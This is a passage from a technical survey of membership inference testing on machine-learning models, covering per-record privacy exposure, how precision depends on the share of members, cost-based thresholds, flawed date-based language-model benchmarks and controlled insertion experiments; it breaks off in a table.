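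The team tested both corrections on 100 census records and 100 medical images. For comparison, they trained models on samples from a much larger population. The uncorrected AUC was too high, and the error grew as the training sets took up more of the pool. Both corrections reduced the error. On the census data, the simple correction tended to underestimate the AUC when that share was large, and the more careful one generally stayed closer. The team recommends at least the simple correction for any audit with shadow models, since it needs no extra training.

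### Some records are far more exposed than others

Correct averages can still hide the people most at risk. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) gives the extreme example of a "name and shame" algorithm, which publishes only whether one particular person is in the dataset. Across a dataset of size D, no attack on this algorithm can have a TPR more than 1/D above its FPR, so with a large enough dataset the algorithm looks private even though the person it names has no privacy.

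They then measured how much the risk varied between pictures in CIFAR-10. They ran LiRA on 20,000 models trained on random halves of the dataset, and set a separate threshold for each picture so that its own FPR was at most 0.1%. The most exposed picture had a TPR of 99.9%. The usual measurement, with one threshold for the whole dataset, gave a TPR of about 4%.

Each picture was absent from about 10,000 of the models, so a 0.1% false-positive rate allows around ten wrong flags. The rates for individual pictures are therefore uncertain, and picking the highest of 50,000 estimates favours those that are too high by chance. But chance can't plausibly explain a TPR of 99.9% over thousands of runs. The most exposed pictures were also the kinds one would expect. Some were mislabelled, such as people labelled "truck", and others were unusual, such as a boat on land.

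More training data reduces the average risk faster than it reduces the risk to the most exposed record. Tobaben and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers and measured each record's TPR across 257 models. In their simplified theoretical model, the gap between the TPR and the FPR is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples per class, so quadrupling the examples halves the gap. The experiments roughly matched this for most of the exposed records the team tracked. For the most exposed record, quadrupling the examples reduced the gap by only about 31%.

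They extrapolated these trends to estimate how much data would lower the TPR to the limit that differential privacy with ε = 1 would guarantee. At an FPR of 10%, they estimated 160 examples per class for the average record and 7 million for the worst one. The second number is only a rough estimate, but the gap between the two is hard to dismiss.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, extended this work to real patients in a study published in *Nature*. They used seven medical datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, heart traces and emergency-department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, keeping all of a patient's records together. They then calculated an AUC for every record from the means and variances of its scores in models trained with and without it:

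AUC = Φ[(mean with − mean without) / √(variance with + variance without)].

Each patient's score was the highest AUC among their records, since identifying one record is enough to reveal that the patient was in the data. In every dataset, a small group of patients was highly exposed, while the attack's overall results were close to random guessing. Knolle's team says this held even when they measured overall success at FPRs as low as 0.01%, so using a stricter threshold than the usual 0.1% would not have revealed the problem.

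Larger models exposed more people. On a dataset of skin images, none of the patients had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest model, but about one in ten did with the largest model tested. (That dataset doesn't identify patients, so the team treated each image as a separate person.)

Some patient groups were also more exposed than others. Among the most exposed 1% of emergency-department records, those of patients with Medicaid insurance were 126% more common than in the whole dataset, and those of Black patients were 31% more common. In the mammography data, images with findings suspicious for cancer appeared among the most exposed records almost 13 times as often as expected. The most overrepresented groups were mostly small, which suggests that rarity explains part of the pattern, although the correlation with group size was only weak to moderate.

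Knolle and colleagues call an AUC of 0.95 or more "near-perfect", which is generous if the attacker must avoid false positives. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a TPR of only 22% at 0.1% FPR. An AUC of 0.99 corresponds to 58%, and 0.999 to 90%.

The finite-pool bias may also have raised their figures, because each model trained on half of the available patients. In the worst case, where all the variation in scores came from the choice of patients, correcting an AUC of 0.95 would reduce it to 0.88. Taking the highest AUC among each patient's records adds a smaller bias. With 200 models, a harmless record's AUC has a standard error of about 0.04, so a patient with 20 harmless records might reach about 0.58 by chance. Neither bias could give a safe patient an AUC close to 1, so the main finding still holds, but the number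 of patients above any particular cutoff is less certain.

### Can anyone afford to measure each record?

The usual reply is that measuring per-record rates at low FPRs takes too much computation. At the six minutes per model that Carlini's team reported for CIFAR-10, training 20,000 models would take 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks on one machine. That is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. Jälkö and colleagues agree that searching for the record with the highest TPR at a low FPR is computationally infeasible.

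This is a good reason not to demand a separate 0.1% threshold for every record, but it doesn't justify presenting the pooled TPR as anyone's personal risk, because auditors can measure how uneven the risk is with less computation. Knolle and colleagues estimate that all their experiments would take about 900 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. Their AUC needs far fewer models than a count of rare errors because it requires estimating only two means and two variances per record.

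The drawback of this saving is that a record's AUC may miss rare leaks. Suppose training exposes a record completely in 5% of runs and not at all in the others. Its AUC is 0.525, barely better than chance, but its TPR at 0.1% FPR is about 5%. Jälkö and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that the AUC's accuracy still depends on the number of models.

Aerni and colleagues kept the TPR at 0.1% FPR but measured it on records chosen to resemble the most exposed ones. They gave 500 CIFAR-10 pictures random wrong labels and trained 64 models, each with a random half of these canaries. This produced about 16,000 non-member trials, so a 0.1% FPR corresponds to about 16 false positives. The pooled ROC curve closely matched that of the single most exposed picture in the 20,000-model experiment. Pooling works much better here because the canaries are similarly exposed, so their average describes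 each one reasonably well. When the researchers instead pooled the 500 most exposed ordinary pictures, the TPR was only 63%, because exposure drops quickly below the very top of that ranking.

In tests of five defences meant to protect privacy without a mathematical guarantee, this method measured about ten times the leakage that the standard evaluation had suggested, and the ranking of the defences changed. Part of the increase came from attacks adapted to each defence.

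Auditors have to choose canaries carefully. They learn nothing from mislabelled canaries if the defence ignores labels, and if they use many pictures of boats on land, the model will learn that boats can be on land, which makes each picture less unusual. Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025) use random token sequences as their worst-case canaries in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*.

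An auditor who can train only one model can still look for the records most likely to be exposed. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* proposes a score that combines how badly the model fits a record with how unusual the record is at the model's last layer. This score was better than the loss or the size of the gradient at finding the records most exposed to LiRA and similar attacks. It ranks records without estimating any error rate, so a hospital could use it to decide which patients' records to examine first, but not to learn how often a test would wrongly flag them.

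## How likely is it that a flagged record was really in the training data?

The chance that a flagged record was in the training data depends on the test's TPR, its FPR and the share of members among the records tested. At an FPR of 0.1%, nine in ten flags could be correct, or only one in ten, depending on that share.

### From error rates to precision

Let π be the prevalence, the share of members among the tested records. Out of N records, the test flags πN × TPR members and (1 − π)N × FPR non-members, so

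precision = π·TPR / [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR].

The same formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a flagged record is a member equal the odds before the test, π/(1 − π), multiplied by TPR/FPR. LiRA's TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10 multiplies the odds by 84. If one record in ten is a member, the odds rise from 1:9 to 84:9, a precision of 90%. If only 1,000 of 100,000 records are members, the test flags 84 of them and 99 non-members, so precision is 46%. With 100 members, it flags about 8 of them and 100 non-members, and precision is 8%.

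The next table applies the formula to several of LiRA's 2021 results.

| Dataset and FPR | TPR/FPR | Precision, 1 in 2 members | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 0.1% | 276 | 99.6% | 97% | 74% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1% | 84 | 98.8% | 90% | 46% | 8% |
| WikiText-103, 0.1% | 14 | 93% | 61% | 12% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001% | 2,200 | 99.95% | 99.6% | 96% | 69% |

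All four results look trustworthy when there are equal numbers of members and non-members, as in most experiments. The stricter threshold on CIFAR-10 loses much less precision when members are rare, but it flags only 2.2% of them.

Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, built prevalence into the membership game by making the tested record a member with probability p instead of one half. Their example is a model trained on patients admitted to a hospital during an epidemic, where the non-members are everyone else in the city. They also showed that a large gap between TPR and FPR can be misleading. Differential privacy with an ε of 5 allows a test to catch 99% of members at an FPR of 1%, but if there are 100 non-members for each member, only about half of that test's flags would be right.

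A stricter threshold doesn't always raise precision. In one experiment with equal numbers of members and non-members, a simple loss threshold reached its highest precision, 73%, with an FPR limit of 35%. At the strictest setting, precision averaged about 33%, because easy non-members also had extremely low losses. The attack proposed in the same study therefore ignored records whose loss was too low. On a dataset of shopping records, its best precision was 98% with equal numbers and 97.5% with ten non-members per member.

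*Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) applies the precision formula to LiRA's results on hospital records from Texas. The TPR, read off a published curve, was about 35% at an FPR of 0.1% and 10% at 0.001%. The paper describes two hypothetical attackers. The first knows which hospitals supplied the data, and so faces about 30 non-members for each member. The second knows only that the patients came from Texas, which the paper treats as 240 non-members per member. At an FPR of 0.1%, the formula gives a precision of 92% for the first attacker and 59% for the second. At 0.001%, it gives both a precision above 97%.

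The paper concludes that the risk is extremely low because an attacker could reach 95% precision for only one target in 8,000. Its own figures don't support that, but it also takes the population of Texas to be 2.4 million, about a tenth of the real number. With 2,400 non-members for each member, precision would be 13% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 81% at 0.001%. The attack and the model are the same throughout, and most of the difference comes from what the attacker knew beforehand.

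### When nobody knows the prevalence

Carlini and colleagues preferred the TPR and FPR to precision because the prevalence of members is "often unknown". This is a good reason to publish the two rates. Precision measured on equal numbers of members and non-members applies to almost no real situation, and attacks would be hard to compare if every researcher chose a different mix.

But anyone who acts on a flag has to assume a prevalence, even if implicitly. The Texas paper suggests that researchers publish precision for a common set of mixes, such as one member for every 2, 5, 10 or 50 non-members. Readers can also calculate precision from a ROC curve if it shows low FPRs clearly, so the logarithmic axes that Carlini's team recommended are useful here too.

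When the prevalence is unknown, one can also calculate the minimum needed for a given precision. For 95% precision at an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA needs a prevalence of at least 18% on CIFAR-10 and 58% on WikiText-103. At an FPR of 0.001% on CIFAR-10, it needs a prevalence of only 0.9%. A reader who doubts that 18% of the records are members therefore has reason to doubt that the CIFAR-10 test at an FPR of 0.1% reaches 95% precision.

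An author with one novel has no obvious group of records to compare it with. Novels in general, novels on pirate sites and novels that a chatbot can summarise may all have different chances of being in a training set. The author and the developer can reasonably disagree about which group to use, and no property of the test will settle the disagreement.

### The flagged group and the single record

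Precision describes the flagged records as a group. TPR/FPR is an average likelihood ratio over all scores above the threshold, so it overstates the evidence for a record that barely exceeds it and understates the evidence for one with a very high score.

Doctors face the same problem with blood tests. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) gives an example in which a fasting blood sugar of 98 mg/dL or more counts as a positive test for diabetes. A positive result is 12 times as likely in someone with diabetes as in someone without it, but a reading of exactly 98 is only 2.68 times as likely. If one patient in ten has diabetes, a patient known only to have tested positive has a 57% chance of having it, while a patient whose reading was exactly 98 has about a 23% chance. On a ROC curve, the ratio for a positive result is the slope of the straight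 line from the origin to the point for that threshold, and the ratio for an exact reading is the slope of the curve at that point. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh note that published papers often confuse the two ratios.

The gap can be just as large in membership tests. For the earlier bell curves with a shift of 3, a threshold of 3.09 gives an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 46.4%. A flag multiplies the odds of membership by 464 on average, but a score of exactly 3.09 multiplies them by only 118. If one record in a hundred is a member, 82% of flagged records are members, but the probability of membership is 54% for a record at the threshold and 99.7% for one with a score of 5.

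A tester who knows a record's score should therefore use the likelihood ratio for that score. LiRA estimates this ratio for each record, so in principle the tester can multiply it by the prior odds without setting a threshold. But the estimate is least reliable for extreme scores, where it depends heavily on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. The ratio for the flagged group as a whole is easier to measure because it needs only counts of flagged records.

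### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A tester can calculate the best threshold from the prior probability of membership and the harm each kind of error does. Let q be that prior probability, A the harm of wrongly flagging a non-member, and B the harm of missing a member. Let L be the likelihood ratio of the record's score.

1. After the test, the odds of membership are L × q/(1 − q).
2. Flagging the record has an expected cost of A times the probability that it is a non-member.
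3. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of B times the probability that it is a member.
4. Flagging is therefore cheaper when the odds of membership exceed A/B, which means

L > [(1 − q)/q] × (A/B).

The right-hand side is the prior odds against membership times the cost ratio. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, for any error costs, some threshold on the likelihood ratio minimises expected cost. So the cost rule picks one of the tests that are optimal under the Neyman-Pearson lemma, and it gives a reason for choosing that test's FPR, which the lemma does not.

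Suppose three testers use the bell curves with a shift of 3, and each thinks that one record in ten is a member. A developer has poor records of its old training data and wants to find customer files that may be in it. Missing one is 20 times as bad as checking a file for nothing. A privacy attacker thinks a wrong flag is five times as bad as a miss. A publisher preparing an accusation thinks it is 99 times as bad. (All of these cost ratios are invented.)

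| Tester | Likelihood ratio needed | Score threshold | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.45 | 1.23 | 10.9% | 96% |
| Attacker | 45 | 2.77 | 0.28% | 59% |
| Accuser | 891 | 3.76 | 0.008% | 22% |

The developer should flag some records whose scores are slightly more typical of non-members, because checking them takes little effort. The accuser needs an FPR far below 0.1%. If the accuser thought only one book in a thousand was a member, the threshold would rise to about 5.3 and the test would catch 1% of members. The FPR would then be about one in 20 million, which is too low for any audit to verify by counting false positives.

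A fixed FPR implies a cost ratio, meaning how bad a wrong flag is relative to a miss, even if the auditor never chose one. In this example, an FPR of 0.1% is the best choice for someone who thinks that one record in ten is a member and that a wrong flag is 13 times as bad as a miss. If one record in a thousand is a member, it is best for someone who thinks a miss is more than eight times as bad as a wrong flag, which is a strange view for someone making an accusation. With a shift of 1 and one member in ten, the same FPR implies that a wrong flag is about 1.5 times as bad as a miss. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* raises a similar objection to a common rule for setting thresholds on medical tests, and argues that researchers should state their cost ratio openly.

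*On the use of receiver operating characteristic curve analysis* (Habibzadeh, 2024) applies the cost rule to significance levels in medical research and concludes that no single level suits every study. In one example, a drug has an even chance of working, and missing a real effect is a quarter as serious as a false claim. The best significance level is 0.016 with 100 patients in each group but 0.0005 with 300, because a larger trial can use a stricter level and still miss few real effects. Similarly, an auditor with a stronger membership test will often do better with a lower FPR.

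People rarely agree on how bad each kind of error is. An author and an AI company will judge the harm of a false accusation very differently, and a privacy attacker won't publish how they weigh false positives against missed members. But the auditor can still state which priors and error weights a threshold would suit, so that others can see whether theirs are similar.

### LiRA against models that overfit less

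The precision figures above rest on the assumptions that a benchmark's TPR also applies to the model being tested and that the tester can set the threshold to achieve the intended FPR. Jebreel and Sánchez checked both. They ran LiRA on CIFAR-10 classifiers trained in three ways. The first followed the original 2021 setup. The second added regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. They distorted the training pictures in more ways, randomly switched off parts of the network during training, and penalised large weights more heavily. The third combined regularisation with transfer learning, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet.

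They trained 256 models of each kind and used each one in turn as the target. To imitate an outside attacker, they set the threshold for each target to the median of the thresholds that gave the intended FPR on the other 255 models. The table shows the results for an intended FPR of 0.1%. The TPR column uses thresholds set on the target itself, and the last three columns use the median threshold from the other models.

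| Training | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Achieved FPR | Precision, 1 in 10 members | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 93.6% | 10.3% | 0.101% | 92% | 51% |
| Regularised | 94.1% | 2.7% | 0.189% | 73% | 22% |
| Regularised, with transfer learning | 97.0% | 0.5% | 0.112% | 37% | 5% |

The models that leaked less were also slightly more accurate. The original classifiers seemed fairly sound judging by their accuracy, but their average loss on new pictures was 71 times their loss on training pictures. Regularisation reduced this ratio to 1.9, and adding transfer learning reduced it to 1.4. Across 41 configurations, models with a higher loss ratio were generally more vulnerable, and Jebreel and Sánchez suggest using the ratio as a warning sign because it takes little computation and doesn't require running an attack. It is only a rough guide, since a classifier of shopping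 records with a ratio of 1.7 had a TPR of 4.5%, higher than the regularised CIFAR-10 models had.

At an intended FPR of 0.1%, precision fell mostly because the attack was weaker. Even if the actual FPR had been exactly 0.1%, TPRs of 2.7% and 0.5% would have given precisions of only about 75% and 37% when one record in ten was a member.

The thresholds were less reliable at an intended FPR of 0.001%. Each model had about 25,000 non-members, so this rate allows only 0.25 false positives per model. A threshold set on the target's own scores therefore flagged no non-members, and measured precision was 100% at any prevalence. With thresholds from the other models, the regularised classifiers had an average FPR of 0.033%, 33 times the intended rate. Precision averaged 91% over the target models when one record in ten was a member, and 67% when one in a hundred was.

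Those averages overstate how reliable the flags are overall, because they give every model equal weight, however many non-members it wrongly flags. If one record in ten is a member, the average error rates imply that only about 43% of the flags pooled from all 256 models would be correct. The standard deviation of the FPR was 0.47%, which would fit one model with an FPR of about 7.5% and 255 others close to the intended rate. An attacker with only one target model can't easily tell whether its FPR is unusually high.

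Part of the decline comes from the version of LiRA used. Jebreel and Sánchez also ran a version that uses the same variance for every record. Its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 3.5% instead of 2.7% against the regularised models, and 0.8% instead of 0.5% with transfer learning. Its thresholds also transferred better. At an intended FPR of 0.001% on the regularised models, its actual FPR was 0.002%, and its precision averaged 97% when one record in ten was a member. A sensible attacker would switch to this version, so the strongest remaining attack is somewhat better than the table suggests, though still much weaker than in 2021.

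They then repeated the procedure 12 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seeds, and for each run listed the records that LiRA caught as members in at least one model. At an FPR of 0.1%, 18,132 records appeared on at least one list, but only 2,748 appeared on all 12. At 0.001%, the numbers were 4,833 and 367. The lists varied this much partly because a record needed to be caught in only one of the 128 models trained on it, but requiring more catches made them only slightly more consistent.

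Rankings varied less between runs. Jebreel and Sánchez ranked the records by how far their likelihood ratios differed between models trained with and without them. In all 12 runs, the top 500 included the same 134 records, and most of the others that dropped out of the top 500 stayed within the top 3%. A developer looking for exposed records should therefore take a generous number from the top of the ranking.

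The flags can be correct even if the list changes, because an attack can catch a member in one run and miss it in the next. For someone testing one deployed model, precision matters more than whether a retrained model would give the same list. These results all come from small and medium-sized classifiers, and Jebreel and Sánchez caution that large generative models may behave differently.

### How many published attacks are reliable?

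In a separate review, Jebreel and colleagues asked whether 13 well-known attacks on classifiers would threaten anyone's privacy in practice. They set five conditions.

- **Disclosure:** the training data must cover a whole population, all records that match what the attacker already knows about the person must share the same confidential details, and that prior knowledge must be plausible.
- **Overfitting:** the model's accuracy on training data must be at most 10 percentage points above its accuracy on new data.
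- **Competitiveness:** its accuracy on new data must be within 5% of the best available model's.
- **Reliability:** the attack must find some members at an FPR near zero, with a precision of at least 95% when one record in ten is a member.
- **Cost:** the attack must be affordable, which they doubted if it required several extra models.

Of 61 combinations of attack and dataset, 16 (26%) met the reliability condition. No attack met all the conditions. Only 10 of the 37 combinations with enough published information met the overfitting condition, and 12 of 50 met the competitiveness condition. Eight of the 13 attacks, including LiRA, required a lot of computation.

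The reliability condition is a useful benchmark, but the count of 16 depends partly on which FPR each original paper reported. At an FPR of 0.1%, the condition requires a TPR of at least 17.1%, about twice what LiRA achieved on CIFAR-10 in 2021. The review still counts that attack as reliable because it uses the result at an FPR of 0.001%, where precision is 99.6%. For LiRA's result on shopping records, the review uses an FPR of 0.1%, and the attack fails with a precision of 82%.

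The review also accepts any attack that had 100% precision on equal numbers of members and non-members, on the grounds that an FPR of zero stays zero at any prevalence. But a measured FPR of zero doesn't guarantee that the true FPR is zero. Jayaraman and colleagues' attack on a collection of news articles had 100% precision with equal numbers, but averaged 93% with ten non-members for each member. Some of the attacks the review accepted had identified only one to three members, too few to estimate precision reliably.

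Other conditions are stricter than they look. The best CIFAR-10 accuracy in the review is 99.5%, so the regularised classifiers in Jebreel and Sánchez's study, which reach 94.1%, would count as uncompetitive. The condition on computation makes sense for an attacker but not for a developer, who may be willing to train 256 small models to find a leak.

The disclosure condition rests on what the review calls a paradox. If the training data covers only part of a population, a target can plausibly claim that someone else's similar record was in it, and if it covers everyone, membership is no secret. The argument is convincing for a short record that many people could share, but much less convincing for a detailed medical scan from a study of HIV patients, where few people could have a matching record and being in the study reveals the diagnosis. The review gives stronger evidence that researchers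 have tested attacks under favourable conditions than that membership inference is harmless.

### Limiting the share of wrong flags

A tester with many records can aim directly for a low false-discovery rate, the expected share of non-members among the flagged records, without knowing what share of all the records are members. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for doing this that works on top of existing attacks.

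1. Collect a calibration set of records that are known to be non-members, and give each one a membership score.
2. For each tested record, calculate a p-value: the share of scores at least as member-like as its own, among the calibration scores and the record's own score.
3. Sort the p-values of all T tested records from smallest to largest.
4. Find the largest rank m at which the p-value is no more than αm/T, where α is the highest acceptable false-discovery rate. Flag the first m records.

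The last two steps are the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method. With 1,000 tested records and an α of 10%, the procedure flags at least 50 of them if the 50th smallest p-value is 0.005 or less. To flag just one record, it needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less, which requires at least 9,999 calibration scores. The threshold becomes stricter when few records look like members, whereas precision falls if the FPR is fixed at 0.1%.

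Zhao and colleagues proved that the expected share of flags that are wrong is at most α times the share of non-members among the tested records. The proof assumes that a tested non-member is exchangeable with the calibration records, meaning that swapping them would not change the joint distribution. The assumption fails if, for example, the calibration records are newer articles or come from another source.

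Their procedure also assumes that scores from different models are comparable, because the calibration scores come from surrogate models that the tester trains, while the tested record's score comes from the target model. Even if the records are exchangeable, the two kinds of score may differ, just as LiRA's thresholds didn't always carry over between models in Jebreel and Sánchez's experiments. A tester who can score the calibration records on the target model avoids this problem.

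The experiments suggest that the assumption matters. On CIFAR-10, with LiRA, an α of 15% and equal numbers of members and non-members, 14.5% of the flags were wrong. Since half the tested records were non-members, Zhao and colleagues' theorem gives a limit of 7.5%, about half the measured rate. They considered the result close to their guarantee, and it is below 15%. They reported results for test sets with 25% or 50% non-members, so their tests don't show how well the method works when members are rare.

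A low false-discovery rate can also mislead an accuser, because the share of wrong flags counts as zero whenever the procedure flags nothing. Suppose a publisher tests its catalogue with the false-discovery rate capped at 10%, and the developer used none of the books. The procedure could flag books in one run out of ten and still meet the cap, even though every flag would be wrong.

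## How well does the test identify documents used to train a language model?

To measure a false-positive rate, a tester needs records that the model certainly didn't train on but that otherwise resemble its training data. Researchers who study image classifiers get these by holding out a random half of a dataset. Most makers of large language models have released no such held-out set, and many keep the training data secret. Outside researchers therefore assembled their own sets of members and non-members after a model came out, and differences between the two sets made many of the early results unreliable.

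### Members from before the cutoff, non-members from after it

Researchers have usually chosen the test documents by date. WikiMIA, a benchmark from 2023, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events in 2023 or later. A model trained between those dates had probably seen the older pages and couldn't have seen the newer ones. In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) counted at least ten new attacks on language models in 2024 alone. Most of the recent studies they reviewed used data collected this way, and many reported AUCs of about 0.8.

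However, old and new pages differ in ways that have nothing to do with training. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) measured these differences with "blind" classifiers, which use the documents but not the model. The simplest one labelled a WikiMIA page a member if the latest date in its text was before 2023. At an FPR of 5%, it identified 52.3% of members, while the best published attack, which did use the model, identified 43.2%. A classifier that learned which words were more common in members identified 94.7%.

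Das and colleagues tried eight datasets and beat the best published result on all of them. These are six of the eight:

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
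| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI image captions | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |

Several of these datasets came from researchers who knew about the problem and had tried to fix it. The Gutenberg dataset, for example, contains only books published between 1850 and 1910. Project Gutenberg added the members to its website before February 2019 and the non-members later, and in the meantime it had changed the ending of some links from ".htm" to ".html". Small differences like this were enough to identify 55.1% of members. Without the website's formatting, the words of the books still identified 16.6%.

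LAION-MI uses foreign captions translated into English as non-members, with captions selected so that members and non-members are hard to tell apart on average. But the translation software never produced a non-breaking space, a character that appeared in 0.3% of the members. Flagging captions that contain this character therefore gives a TPR of 0.3% with almost no false positives, three times what guessing achieves at an FPR of 0.1%. Matching two groups on average doesn't match their extremes, so this problem is most serious at the low false-positive rates that Carlini and colleagues recommended.

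A high score on one of these datasets is no longer good evidence that an attack detects training, because a blind classifier can also succeed on them. That success doesn't prove that the published attacks learned nothing from the model, and some of the margins are tiny, such as 2.7% against 2.5%. A false-positive rate measured on the newer pages is also a poor guide to the rate for older pages that the model never saw, which are the non-members that matter in a dispute.

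Meeus and colleagues found similar differences in six datasets, using their own word-counting classifier. They suggest four remedies: using a random split where the developer has published one, inserting unique random sequences into the training data, fine-tuning a model on a random part of a small dataset, and correcting statistically for differences in data collected afterwards. A random split gives the cleanest comparison, but few models have one. Random sequences are easy to control but differ from ordinary documents. Fine-tuning often repeats the data many times, which makes members easier to detect.

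Das and colleagues recommend testing on models whose developers drew the training data at random from a larger public pool. If the developers also filtered their sample, the tester must apply the same filter to the rest of the pool before using it as non-members. *A Missing Testbed for LLM Pre-Training Membership Inference Attacks* takes a similar approach. It samples members and non-members uniformly from pretraining data, removes duplicates and runs statistical tests for any remaining differences between the two groups. *CheckMIABench*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, introduces another benchmark built in response to the same failures.

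### Attacks on randomly held-out text

The Pile, a public collection of text, has an official test set, so researchers can compare members and non-members from the same source. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) used it to test five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. The attacks used the loss itself, the loss minus another language model's loss, the loss divided by the text's compressed size, the loss compared with the loss on slightly altered copies of the text, and the average loss on the least likely tokens.

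No attack had an AUC above 0.6, except on computer code from GitHub. For the 12-billion-parameter model trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, the plain loss had an AUC of 0.513 and the best attack had 0.558. That attack compared the target model with a second model, which Duan's team had to choose by trial and error. Ideally, the second model would be trained on similar but separate data, which is hard to arrange when most developers collect text from the same web.

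Duan and colleagues suggest two causes for the poor results. The first is that developers usually train on each document about once, among billions or trillions of other tokens, so no single document changes the model much. When models were trained for several passes over their data, the attacks worked better with each additional pass. The second cause is that non-members share many phrases with members. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia non-member also appeared in the training data, as did 39.3% of those in an arXiv non-member. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, though, because the attacks did best on GitHub, which had the highest overlap, at 76.9%.

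These results did not show whether the attacks were too weak or the models had retained too little of their training data. Unlike LiRA, none of the five attacks trained its own reference models.

### LiRA with thousands of language models

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models to run LiRA properly. The models had between 10 million and about 1 billion parameters and were trained on C4, a collection of web pages. For each attack, they used 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of a pool of documents. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

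For the main comparison, they trained each model once on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA beat guessing at every size but never reached an AUC of 0.7. If the scores for members and non-members followed bell curves of equal width, the highest AUC would give a TPR of only 0.9% at an FPR of 0.1%. Jälkö and colleagues showed that drawing every training set from one pool makes models more alike than they should be, so these figures may be slightly too high.

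Hayes's team had expected roughly the same result at each size because the amount of training data grew in proportion to the model. They had no firm explanation for the drop at 489 million parameters. When they trained every model on the same 8.3 million documents, larger models were consistently easier to attack.

Training on the same documents repeatedly made a much bigger difference. A model with 140 million parameters trained on about 524,000 documents had an AUC of 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two and nearly 1 after thirteen. With about 7 million documents, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes, but at the lowest FPRs, the TPR was sometimes lower after later passes than after earlier ones. An auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether more passes made the model leakier, depending on whether they looked only at the AUC or only at the TPR at a very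 low FPR.

Retraining the same model in a different random order could change LiRA's answer for a particular document. Across 64 target models, the chance that LiRA would identify a given member averaged 54%, with a typical standard deviation of 14 percentage points between targets. The final version of *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that many of LiRA's decisions about individual documents are statistically indistinguishable from coin flips.

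Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve. Other attacks might do better, because this version of LiRA reduces each document to its average loss. Rossi and colleagues instead fitted LiRA's bell curves to the losses on every token, including how the losses on different tokens vary together. For a 128-token passage, this requires estimating 8,128 correlations, far too many for a few dozen reference models, so they used a method that pulls noisy estimates towards a simpler pattern.

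At an FPR of 0.01%, this raised the TPR by a factor of up to 87.5. The language experiments used a small network trained from scratch and a larger model that the team fine-tuned, so the gain may be smaller for ordinary documents seen once during pretraining. But the improvement shows that plain LiRA can miss a great deal of memorisation at the rates where auditors now compare attacks.

### Coin flips in a real training run

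In October 2026, Banaei and colleagues published the closest approach so far to a controlled experiment on a real language model's training. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training, a stage called mid-training, and flipped a coin to decide which document from each of 7,814 matched pairs to insert. The Allen Institute's released model, trained with the same random seed, served as the control.

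The documents, mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the StackExchange question-and-answer websites, replaced 0.135% of the tokens. The team scored each document by its average log-probability per token under their model minus its average under the control.

The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document in each pair added to the training data once. The team checked that the documents were new by searching all the released training data for shared passages of 40 words or more. They used the other pairs to test repeated documents, edited versions of familiar pages and artificial text.

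Training on a document just once clearly left a trace. The inserted document scored higher than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, and the average difference was 0.0221 per token. If insertion had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The team used this to calculate how much the average would vary by chance, and the actual average was 40 standard deviations from zero.

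Without the control, little of this evidence was visible. The plain loss had an AUC of 0.519, and the best score that used only the target model had 0.566. These scores mostly measure how predictable a document is, and the team had matched the pairs on predictability. The scores' reliance on predictability also helps explain their high results on date-based benchmarks, where old and new documents can differ in predictability.

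### An AUC that flatters the test

With the control as reference, the AUC was 0.767. Two bell curves of equal width with that AUC would be 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the TPR at a 1% FPR was well below what they would give. The gap is proportionally much wider at a 0.1% FPR.

| FPR | Two equal bell curves | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.8% | 3.8% |
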